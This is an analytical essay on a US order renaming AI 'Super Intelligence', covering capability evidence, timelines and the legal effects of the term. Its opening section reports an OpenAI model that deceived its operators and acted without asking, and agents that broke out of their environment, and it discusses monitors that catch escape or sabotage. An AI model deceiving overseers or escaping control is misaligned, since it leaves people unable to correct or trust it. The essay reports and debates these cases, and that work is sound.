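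Those figures are invented, and nobody outside OpenAI can easily tell whether anything like this has happened. Mowshowitz also accepts that monitors which see both a model's reasoning and its actions can catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape, at least for now. The evidence shows models becoming more capable from one release to the next while some measures of control stay the same or get worse, but it doesn't show that OpenAI has lost control of its models.

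### The case that the safeguards worked

Supporters of self-regulation can see the same episode as a success. OpenAI's testers looked for bad behaviour and found it before any customer had the model. The company then gave up a planned launch in a very competitive market, although no law required it to, and its head of safety systems told reporters why. On this view, a withheld model doesn't prove that control has failed, because safety tests, like crash tests for cars, are meant to find faults.

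OpenAI had also paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, after its agents broke out to Hugging Face in July. During the pause, it isolated its systems better, expanded monitoring and raised its alignment thresholds. It delayed some larger runs of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and did not restart one large run until 28 August. Companies lose time and computing power when they pause training, so these pauses are better evidence of good faith than a statement of principles.

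Publicity is a less plausible motive for withholding the model in 2026 than it was in 2019. That February, OpenAI declined to release the full version of its language model GPT-2 because people might misuse it, and critics accused the company of advertising how powerful the model was. It released the full version in November. Calling a model too powerful to release promotes it, but saying that it deceives its operators and acts without asking is close to the worst thing a company can say about an agent it hopes to sell to businesses.

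The favourable reading is therefore right about this decision, as far as anyone outside the company can judge. That reading is harder to extend to voluntary safeguards in general, and it doesn't support the White House accord, because OpenAI made the decision before its president signed the accord. Catching one faulty model also doesn't show how many faults the same tests miss. OpenAI both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, so it could lower the standard when a rival was ahead.

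Withholding a model from the public also leaves some of the danger in place. Jain said that OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company as well as after release. The agents that got out in July had not been released. If researchers go on working with the same base model, as Davis reports, its safety depends on internal controls that customers and the government have little chance to inspect. *OpenAI pulls GPT-6.1 Astra release after model falls short on safety* (Young, 2026) reports that on the day news of the cancellation spread, OpenAI was also apologising for its response to AI breaches of Australian government systems. The need for that apology weakens the case for leaving a company to handle its own incidents.

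An earlier set of promises gives a rough idea of how well this approach works across the industry. Starting in 2023, sixteen companies made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden White House. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues used public information to score how well each company had kept them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero on protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model. Some of them may have had good security without saying so, which means the low scores partly reflect a lack of disclosure, but outsiders still can't rely on promises they have no way to check.

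The spread in those scores is a serious problem for the accord because voluntary safeguards depend on how much each company cares about them, and the public is still exposed to the company that cares least. OpenAI's decision kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market but did not limit what anyone else could release in October.

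## Whether current systems meet the definitions

Experts hold that today's technology is still far from superintelligence, according to *Qué hay tras el afán de Trump por rebautizar la IA* (2026), a Deutsche Welle article that the Chilean site El Mostrador published three days after the signing. In Deutsche Welle's Portuguese-language *Especialistas* (2026), specialists call the renaming marketing. A week later, Alvear (2026), in *Donald Trump y la superinteligencia*, pointed out that a change of name doesn't demonstrate abilities beyond human ones. That is true, but a name chosen for bad reasons can still fit, so deciding whether this one does requires measuring what current systems can do.

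Gebru and Bender (2026), two long-standing critics of the industry, gave more specific reasons for doubt before the big results of November. In *主張：「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな* (roughly, "Is superintelligence near? Don't be fooled by AI companies' hype"), they examined the summer's publicity about models that break into computers and models that do original mathematics. They concluded that the break-ins resulted from poor security and that the mathematics was less new than it looked. The first point still holds, because poor security reduces the skill a break-in requires, but the second has become less convincing since November.

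The boldest statement on the other side came from Sam Altman, who said on a podcast on 25 July that "we are now, like, in the singularity". An academic disputed this in *We are not ‘in the singularity’ with AI* (Mapping Ignorance, 2026). Even if Altman is right, the singularity concerns how fast AI is improving, and progress can be very fast while every existing system still falls short of superintelligence. The case that AI has already surpassed every human in at least one field depends mostly on mathematics.

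### Mathematics

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. The hypothesis concerns a function that starts out as the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Here s is a complex number, a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. The sum settles on a value only when a is greater than 1, but mathematicians have a standard way of extending the function to other values of s. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Riemann conjectured that at all its other zeros a is exactly 1/2. The zeros determine how far the number of primes below a given point strays from a smooth estimate, and if Riemann was right, it strays about as little as possible.

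Alpöge published the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean checks whether each step follows from the definitions and earlier results, which is a much stricter test than asking another language model whether the argument looks convincing (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). The proof runs to 17 million lines, probably more Lean code than people had ever written (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). A day later, independent mathematicians reported that several proof-checkers had accepted every step. There is no version that a person could sensibly read. Alpöge's attempt to produce one passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

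Hardly anyone expected this so soon. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Forecasters with strong track records gave a 10% chance that another of the seven Millennium problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each, would be solved by the end of the year.

The result has a particular meaning for people who worry about superintelligence. In his 2014 book, Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that is asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis and converts the solar system into computing hardware to do it. After the announcement, Eliezer Yudkowsky called the hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" and compared the news to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Uranium at 15% won't make a practical bomb, but most of the work of enriching it to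 weapons grade is already done. Yudkowsky was warning that AI had come alarmingly close to something dangerous, without claiming that superintelligence had arrived.

There are two reasons to doubt that the proof shows Claude alone can beat every human mathematician. First, Alpöge is an accomplished mathematician who worked with the model, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of the achievement was his. Second, Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof without AI and shown it to other mathematicians months earlier. They are still working through it, but if it holds up, a person proved the same result at about the same time, in a form that other people can read.

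OpenAI's October results are better evidence of what a model can do across many problems with little human help. On 6 October the company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, Retraction Watch reported that month in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, most of them from a single prompt. The Xena Project found in November that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check.

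The success rate is therefore about 9%, which is extraordinarily high for research mathematics, where problems, unlike exam questions, are not known in advance to have answers that can be found. Paul Erdős, probably the most prolific mathematician of the twentieth century, wrote about 1,500 papers in about sixty years, mostly with co-authors. OpenAI posted nearly half that many manuscripts in a day. The comparison overstates the model's achievement, since manuscripts vary greatly in importance, but no person could match its combination of speed and range.

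An AI system is probably already superhuman at mathematics, at least on problems with a definite statement and a checkable proof. But superhuman skill in one field doesn't necessarily imply general intelligence. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 and could do nothing else, although Douglas Hofstadter had guessed in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. Claude is more general than Deep Blue, since the same model can help with zeta functions and draft a lease, but its mathematical results don't show whether it drafts leases better than any lawyer.

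### How long a task can a model finish?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. Length here means how long a human expert takes, not how long the model runs. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which researchers predict that it will succeed half the time, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it. To estimate it, they time people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and have the model attempt the same tasks. They then fit a curve to the results, which has roughly this form:

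P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here, t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that probability is one half.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The best horizon was about one hour in March 2025 and now doubles about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

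With a 27-hour horizon, the model still fails half of the 27-hour tasks. The horizon shrinks quickly as the required reliability rises. If β = 1, an illustrative value, it would be about seven hours at 80% success and about 16 minutes at 99%. The 27-hour figure may be enough for an employer who can check the work and try again, but someone who has to trust the first answer needs the 16-minute one.

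The exact horizons are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the human times were all off by as much as individual people's times differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. METR also leaves out people's failed attempts, which may understate the models' horizons, since counting those attempts raises them by 28% to 47%.

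Ajeya Cotra's forecast shows how hard it is to keep up with this measure, even for a specialist. In January 2026, when the best model had a horizon of about five hours, Cotra guessed 24 hours for the end of the year. By March, a newer model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) decided that the January forecast had been much too conservative. Yet November's 27 hours is close to the original guess. METR had changed its tasks, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the estimates are clearly noisy enough to make a good forecast look bad within two months.

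No time horizon could establish superintelligence, because METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, and a task that no person can do has no such time. A model that completed every METR task would have shown that it can do what skilled people do. To show that a system is far better than people, researchers need problems that people have failed to solve but whose answers they can check. Such problems are hard to find outside mathematics and a few sciences.

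### Paid work and research

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on jobs that clients paid freelancers to do, such as producing an animation, an architectural drawing or a small video game. An agent receives the same brief and files as the freelancer, and passes if human evaluators judge its work at least as good as the freelancer's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2, set to a high level of effort, passed on 41.3%. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each passed on about 21%.

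That sixteenfold rise in thirteen months makes it much harder to argue that AI only does well on artificial puzzles. But the result is still far below what superintelligence requires. The best agent did worse than one ordinary professional, let alone the best in the world, on nearly 59% of the projects. Even a perfect score would only show that agents are as good as the freelancers, since a tie counts as a pass.

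Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, tried something similar with its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the institute. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The result reflects the tastes of one small organisation, but the people judging the work knew exactly what they had wanted, which is rarely true of a public benchmark.

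In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, dated 18 November 2026, OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed unaided 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely with the kind of work. Agents completed 79% of the jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, so the researchers evidently find the agents worth having at those success rates.

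OpenAI's agents succeed roughly half the time on tasks of about three hours, while METR finds horizons of up to 27 hours at a similar success rate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds a much larger gap at an 80% success rate, with horizons projected from METR's data 33 times longer than the one OpenAI sees internally and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam concludes that real work is far messier than the benchmarks and that the charts people cite as evidence of imminent superintelligence overstate what AI can do.

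Estimation methods and task selection explain some of the gap. Naam's larger ratios rest on estimates that convert a general capability score into a METR horizon, not on horizons METR measured. Employees also choose which tasks to give agents, and they choose harder ones as the agents improve, so the mix of tasks inside a company changes. But Naam is probably right about the main cause. METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a clear test of success, whereas a task inside a company may depend on a conversation from months earlier or an undocumented quirk in the code.

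METR also tested work that calls for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), researchers asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. These tests matter because deciding which arguments are good and which experiments are worth running is a large part of intellectual work.

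### Three definitions against the evidence

The table compares this evidence with three of the definitions of superintelligence: Bostrom's, the top general level in Morris and colleagues' scheme, and the one in the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence.

| Definition | What the evidence meets | What it misses | What is untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom: greatly exceeds humans in virtually all domains of interest | Mathematics, and probably much of software if "humans" means ordinary people | Judging arguments and designing evaluations; most freelance projects if "humans" means professionals | Politics, negotiation, leadership and long-term strategy |
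| Morris and colleagues, Level 5 general: beats every human at most of a wide range of non-physical tasks | Perhaps research mathematics | Freelance projects, and the office work Hong tested | Coding against the world's best programmers; learning a new skill over months |
| Statement on Superintelligence: significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | Perhaps research mathematics | Every shortfall in the two rows above | Most other cognitive tasks |

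The middle row shows the clearest failure. If the best agent can't equal one professional on 59% of freelance projects, it can't beat every human on most of them. Those projects are only one sample of non-physical work, and the agent would do much better on a sample heavy on mathematics and programming. But Morris and colleagues require a wide range of tasks, and paid freelance work covers a fairly wide range. The Statement allows even fewer gaps, so a system that fails to reach Level 5 also fails to meet the Statement's definition.

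Bostrom's definition is more open to argument because "humans" could mean people in general. A person picked at random would complete very few of the freelance projects, would not understand the statement of the Riemann hypothesis, and could not do a 27-hour programming task in a year. Claude Fable 5.2 is better than that person in an enormous number of domains, and much better in many of them. This is the most favourable honest reading of "Super Intelligence", and it explains why not everyone finds the term absurd.

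Bostrom almost certainly did not intend the lenient reading. In a 1998 paper, *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, he compared a superintelligence with "the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. The lenient reading also makes the word nearly useless for safety researchers. People rely on the best specialists they can find to check a dangerous machine, not on a randomly chosen person, and for most kinds of work those specialists can still find the models' mistakes.

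The last column is little reason for comfort, because a model may have an untested ability that no one has noticed. No one has a good test of whether a model could outmanoeuvre an experienced politician over two years, and a benchmark of short tasks would not reveal that ability.

### Why ability is so uneven

Much of the unevenness comes from training. Reinforcement learning is easier when a program can score the model's attempts. Lean can check a proof, and tests can check software. Nobody has a program that can score a new research direction, whose value may take years to become clear. Researchers at Epoch AI found signs of faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

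Checkable answers help a second time when people use the model. Suppose that a model has one chance in a thousand of finding a proof on any attempt. Over 5,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

and Lean picks out the one that works. A model that is nearly always wrong can in this way become a system that is nearly always right. The trick doesn't work for a condolence letter or a marketing plan, because someone would have to read 5,000 of them, and even then might choose badly.

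Current systems also have gaps in perception. METR (2026) noted in January that models' time horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve viewing and using a screen, partly because of poor visual perception. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, by then a slightly old model, had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. Definitions limited to cognitive tasks exclude making coffee, but they include reading a screen, which takes up nearly all of the time in many office tasks.

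One weak skill can then spoil a job that mostly uses strong ones. Imagine a project with ten parts, where the agent succeeds 99% of the time at nine of them and 60% of the time at the tenth. If the parts are independent, it completes the whole project

0.99⁹ × 0.6 ≈ 55%

of the time. The client sees an agent that fails nearly half its projects, while a researcher who tests the ten skills separately sees one that is close to perfect at nine of them. Both are right. A large part of the disagreement about how good AI is comes from people measuring at different ends of this sum.

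Human experts also have uneven abilities, but in ways other people have learned to expect. Someone who can prove a deep theorem can almost certainly read a menu and remember what a colleague said an hour ago, so an employer can safely infer these basic abilities from the theorem. That inference fails for AI. In the worst case Williams describes, models might be able to solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

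It is unclear how long this unevenness will last. METR found in its November tests that models were also improving on hard-to-score tasks, though from a lower level. The phrase "virtually all" in Bostrom's definition allows for a few gaps, but the gaps in current systems cover whole areas of ordinary professional work.

### When might the gap close?

If the time horizon METR measures keeps doubling every 3.6 months, models would have even odds of completing year-long checkable tasks in the autumn of 2028. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 74 times the present 27-hour horizon, or a little over six doublings.

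Naam's correction changes this less than it seems to. A factor of 33 is only about five doublings, so if messy work improved at the same rate as METR's tasks, it would lag by about a year and a half. Naam's more important point is that messy work is improving more slowly. OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict, which means the lag is getting longer. This growth rate is the most important number to track, though four months at one company is weak evidence for a trend.

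Others expect progress to speed up because AI now helps to build AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that capabilities at the company were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI means recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR also says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

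Based on that assessment, the forecasters at the AI Futures Project shortened their timelines. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI now speeds up progress by about 1.7 times, which is five months ahead of the scenario some of them published in 2025. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless people deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human team without AI. As recently as August, the most bullish of them gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Such a system would be superhuman in one field, but I. J. Good's argument about machines designing better machines depends on that field.

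Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, changed his mind mainly because of how quickly AI progressed in mathematics. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Models had resolved one fairly well-known conjecture in May and the Riemann hypothesis six months later.

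Inferring ability in AI research from ability in mathematics is only partly sound. Researchers can often test an idea by measuring whether a change to the training method improves the model. But checking a proof takes little compute, while testing an idea about training can occupy thousands of chips for weeks, so a machine researcher can't try 5,000 ideas and keep the best. Choosing which few to try takes judgment, which METR found to be the models' weakest area. This argument could still be wrong, since six months ago people had equally sensible reasons to expect the Riemann hypothesis to remain unsolved for decades.

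The researcher Ege Erdil is much less impressed. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. He had explained his reasons a year and a half earlier in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, an essay for Epoch AI. He argued that research needs computing power as well as researchers, so if a company suddenly had a million machine researchers, most would soon be idle for lack of chips. He also thought that AI's weaknesses in perception and in long, coherent work would take many years to fix.

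Changes in METR's horizons and the Remote Labor Index over the past year have weakened the second of those reasons. METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic, but this weakens the first reason only slightly, because a chip shortage would matter most once machine researchers greatly outnumbered human ones, and at a twofold speed-up that may not have happened yet. Even Erdil, the sceptic in the debate, gives a probability of 20%, which is high for an event of this size within about two years.

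Patel forecasts that in 2030 AI will match the best experts, which still falls short of superintelligence under most of the definitions. The remaining step might be short, because a company with one system as good as the best expert in every field could run thousands of copies of it at once. If the copies worked well together, they would come close to what Bostrom called a collective superintelligence.

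## What the new name does in law

The renaming order borrows its definition from Congress, so a system can count as Super Intelligence even if it fails most freelance projects or couldn't attempt one. In *AI by any other name?*, the privacy and AI lawyer Jennifer Dickey calls the immediate change "linguistic". The name could gain legal force if Congress adopts it, and it may complicate bills that use "superintelligence" in the older sense.

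### Why a loan calculator is Super Intelligence

Section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code, published in govinfo's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative*, defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" in pursuit of objectives that people have set. Such systems use inputs from machines and people to perceive an environment, turn these perceptions into models by automated analysis, and work out options for information or action. Congress enacted the definition on 1 January 2021 as part of a defence bill.

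Suppose that a federal agency lends money to farmers and wants to know who is likely to default. A program analyses several thousand old loans and produces a formula:

P(default) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = −2 + 3d − 0.2y

Here d is the applicant's debt divided by yearly income, and y is the number of years the applicant has farmed. An applicant with a d of 0.5 and a y of 5 has a z of −1.5, which gives about an 18% chance of default. If the agency's limit is 20%, the program recommends the loan.

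This program fits the definition. People set its objective, it uses an application form and a credit record as inputs, automated analysis produced its model, and its recommendation affects whether a farmer gets a tractor. An agency covered by the order should therefore call it Super Intelligence in its next annual report, even though the arithmetic is simple enough to do on a pocket calculator. Lenders have used similar statistical scores since the 1950s.

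A program that only applied a rule written by staff, such as refusing anyone whose debts exceed their income, would be harder to classify, because no automated analysis produced the rule. But the same section describes machine learning as one "application of artificial intelligence", which implies that some AI doesn't learn, so the category could well be broader than the loan example suggests.

The definition applies only to one chapter of the Code, but presidents have used it in their own orders. Joe Biden did so in his 2023 order on AI safety, and Trump did so in January 2025, according to Counsel Stack's *FEDERAL · 15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. Biden's order also defined a much smaller group of "dual-use foundation models", which had at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training) and could pose a serious risk to security, for example by deceiving people to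 evade human control. Trump revoked that order in 2025, and the term "Super Intelligence" doesn't distinguish those models from other AI.

### Contracts and company reports

Dickey advises organisations to prepare for two sets of terms that may refer to the same systems in some settings but not in every legal context. For example, a 2027 federal contract might require a supplier to disclose "any use of Super Intelligence". A supplier that runs the loan program might honestly answer that it uses none. The order's definition would be good evidence of what the agency meant, but defining the term in the contract would prevent a dispute.

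Companies that copy the term in reports to investors take a different risk. Securities law forbids them to mislead investors about important facts, and in March 2024 the SEC collected $400,000 from two investment advisers over false claims about their use of AI. A lender that advertised its credit-scoring software to shareholders as "Super Intelligence" could cite the order in its defence, but shareholders who hadn't read the order might reasonably have expected a more capable system.

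If the SEC makes the term compulsory, as Trump says it will, companies would have a good case under the First Amendment. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision, courts generally let the government require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information. Whether a company's software is "super" is plainly controversial. The SEC lost a similar case in 2014, when a federal appeals court struck down part of a rule that made some companies declare that their products had not been found "conflict free", meaning free of minerals that finance armed groups in or near the Democratic Republic of the Congo. On rehearing in 2015, the court rejected the argument that an official definition made the label factual, reasoning that the government could then force companies to use its preferred language on almost anything.

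### The missing definition

Michael Kratsios's draft definition of SI was due on 28 November. A week later, neither he nor the White House appeared to have published it. He may have delivered it privately, since Dickey and Wiley's lawyers describe a duty to submit the draft but mention no duty to publish it. The legal effect of the renaming depends mostly on what he proposes to do with the definition in the statute.

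If he keeps the old definition and changes only the term, the loan program becomes Super Intelligence in the US Code as well as in press releases. That would take a lot of clerical work but wouldn't change any system's legal status. He could instead propose a narrow definition of SI for frontier models and leave the term "artificial intelligence" unchanged. The Code would then have two categories, and officials would presumably stop using the new name for credit scoring.

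The riskiest choice would be to replace the old definition with a narrow one, because laws that rely on the definition would then no longer cover ordinary prediction software, which already helps decide who gets loans and benefits. An agency with authority to study or set standards for "artificial intelligence" might no longer have clear authority over such software. Wiley's lawyers expect possible changes to the CHIPS and Science Act and to the laws that authorise federal AI standards and research, among others.

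All of these choices need an act of Congress, and Ted Lieu has predicted that members won't even use the term. Amending title 15 would leave other definitions in place. A 2018 defence act, for instance, gives five alternative definitions of artificial intelligence, including a system designed to think or act like a human.

### Bills that define superintelligence

Exactly a year before Trump signed the renaming order, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It defines "artificial intelligence" in nearly the same words as title 15, and then defines "artificial superintelligence" separately. A system falls into the second category if it has all of these characteristics, or if someone could easily modify it to have them:

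- It can work autonomously and effectively for long stretches, in open-ended environments and towards broad objectives.
- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
- It could potentially modify itself in ways that might plausibly get around human control.

This definition requires less ability than Bostrom's, since a system that only matched humans could meet it. But it adds autonomy and the potential to escape control, which Bostrom's leaves out.

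The bill would require developers of "advanced" systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that refused would pay at least $1 million a day. The bill does not ban superintelligence, but the department would prepare options for preventing or managing it, possibly including nationalisation.

A system counts as advanced if its training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, so the main duties don't depend on anyone's idea of superintelligence. Fitting a loan formula to 100,000 old loans takes about 10⁹ operations, assuming 20 facts per loan, 100 passes through the data and five operations per fact. The senators' testing programme would apply to the program only if its training took more than 100 million billion times as many operations.

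The bill also names particular kinds of misbehaviour. "Scheming behavior" includes deceiving a system's designers or operators, and a "loss-of-control scenario" includes operating beyond the scope they intended. The behaviour OpenAI reported in GPT-6.1 Astra fits both descriptions, and neither requires a superintelligence. Naming specific misbehaviour is close to Yudkowsky's advice to name the ability that causes the trouble.

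On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which made Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). They unveiled the bill on 23 September, the day after Trump's UN speech. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face forced dissolution, or the "corporate death penalty". Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, says it is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

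Descriptions of the bill differ on whether a system must surpass human ability to be banned or only match it. The September announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, refers to systems that "surpass human intelligence", and Cappelletti similarly reports that they must exceed human cognitive ability. But Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". It also includes any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, whatever its other abilities.

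The word "match" makes the definition include AGI, and "a broad range" is a lower bar than the "most domains" in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. Chen and colleagues argued in *Nature* that frontier language models already have human-level general intelligence. If a court agreed, the ban as summarised could cover models that companies sell today, and the new agency's duties would include supervising the destruction of superintelligent systems. The sponsors probably don't intend the ban to cover current models, because they propose a separate pause and approval process for advanced AI, which would be pointless if the ban already covered it.

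The table applies each category to three kinds of system.

| Legal category | Loan program | Today's frontier models | Superintelligence in Bostrom's sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| SI in the renaming order | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Advanced" AI in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill | No | Yes, above 10²⁶ training operations | Almost certainly |
| "Artificial superintelligence" in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill | No | Doubtful, because of the "most domains" condition | Yes, if it is also autonomous and could escape control |
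| "Artificial superintelligence" in the Sanders–Casar summary | No | Arguable, because of "match" and "broad range" | Yes |

The order and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill both define AI partly by "human-defined objectives", but safety researchers worry most about a system that pursues objectives nobody gave it. A lawyer could argue that such a system isn't AI, and so can't be artificial superintelligence. The argument would probably fail, because the definitions cover anything that *can* serve human objectives, including a system that has stopped doing so, but a careful drafter would still remove the phrase.

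### Could a ban on superintelligence become a ban on AI?

Courts are unlikely to read a law against superintelligence as a law against everything from chatbots to credit scores, though some people worry they will once the government calls all AI "Super Intelligence". When a statute defines a term, judges follow the definition even if it departs from ordinary speech. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), an executive said his company had fired him for reporting suspected securities violations to senior management. Most people would call him a whistleblower, but the Supreme Court denied him protection under the Dodd-Frank Act because that law defines a whistleblower as someone who reports to the SEC.

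A federal agency couldn't easily broaden the ban either. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts have not had to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. An official who argued that the loan program was illegal because the president calls it Super Intelligence would have to persuade a judge, who would start with the definition Congress wrote.

Still, the word that Congress chooses to define can matter in borderline cases. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), a woman spread irritant chemicals on the door handles and mailbox of her husband's lover. Prosecutors charged her under a law against chemical weapons whose definition, read literally, covered what she did. The Supreme Court set aside the conviction, partly because nobody would ordinarily call those chemicals a chemical weapon. A judge could similarly rely on the ordinary meaning of "superintelligence"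 to decide that the Sanders–Casar ban does not cover existing chatbots. That argument would be weaker if the government's usage had caught on by the time Congress passed the ban, because the word would no longer suggest anything extraordinary. The effect would probably be small, since the bills say "artificial superintelligence", which keeps the word "artificial" that Trump dropped, and one government's official usage is poor evidence of how Americans speak.

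The danger is greater when Congress doesn't define the term. Members often add a single sentence to a spending bill to bar an agency from spending money on something. Before September 2026, a sentence forbidding the Pentagon to spend anything on "developing super intelligence" would have been read as halting a few research projects. Now it could also be read as halting every program that predicts when a truck needs new brakes.

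Agencies would also have to use the order's terms to explain any ban. The Sanders–Casar bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, as Roll Call reports in *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department could keep its statutory name, but its press office might have to announce that the Department of Artificial Intelligence permits most Super Intelligence and prohibits artificial superintelligence. That statement would be legally correct, but a small company checking whether it could keep using its accounting software would need a lawyer to explain it.

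Legislators face the same problem when they speak. In an interview about his bill, Sanders asked whether people really want to develop "a super intelligence" that could act independently of human control, the Associated Press reported. Capitalized, the phrase is Trump's term for the technology Americans already use. An opponent could therefore accuse Sanders of trying to outlaw ordinary software, and people would have to look up the bill's definition to see that the charge was false.

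International agreements are more exposed to the renaming than domestic law, because the executive branch negotiates them. The Sanders–Casar bill would make it US policy to seek agreements that prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. Under the renaming order, American diplomats would write their proposals with "Super Intelligence" as the name for all AI, while their counterparts used "superintelligence" for what they wanted to prevent. A treaty can define its terms, as a statute can, but the negotiators would have to notice the difference before they agreed on a text and preserve it in every language of the treaty.

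## What the new name does to debate about superintelligence risk

The renaming could affect public debate more than the law, because statutes and treaties can define their terms, while in everyday argument people go by what a word already suggests to them. It could affect debate in at least four ways, each of which would leave different evidence.

| Possible effect | What would show it | What could look the same |
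|---|---|---|
| The word stops marking a future threshold | Writers use "superintelligence" for existing products, and people who mean the future kind add "true" or choose another term | Real progress that brings existing systems close to the threshold |
| People conclude that superintelligence has arrived and is harmless | More people say that it exists, and those people worry less and want fewer limits | Growing familiarity with AI at work and at home |
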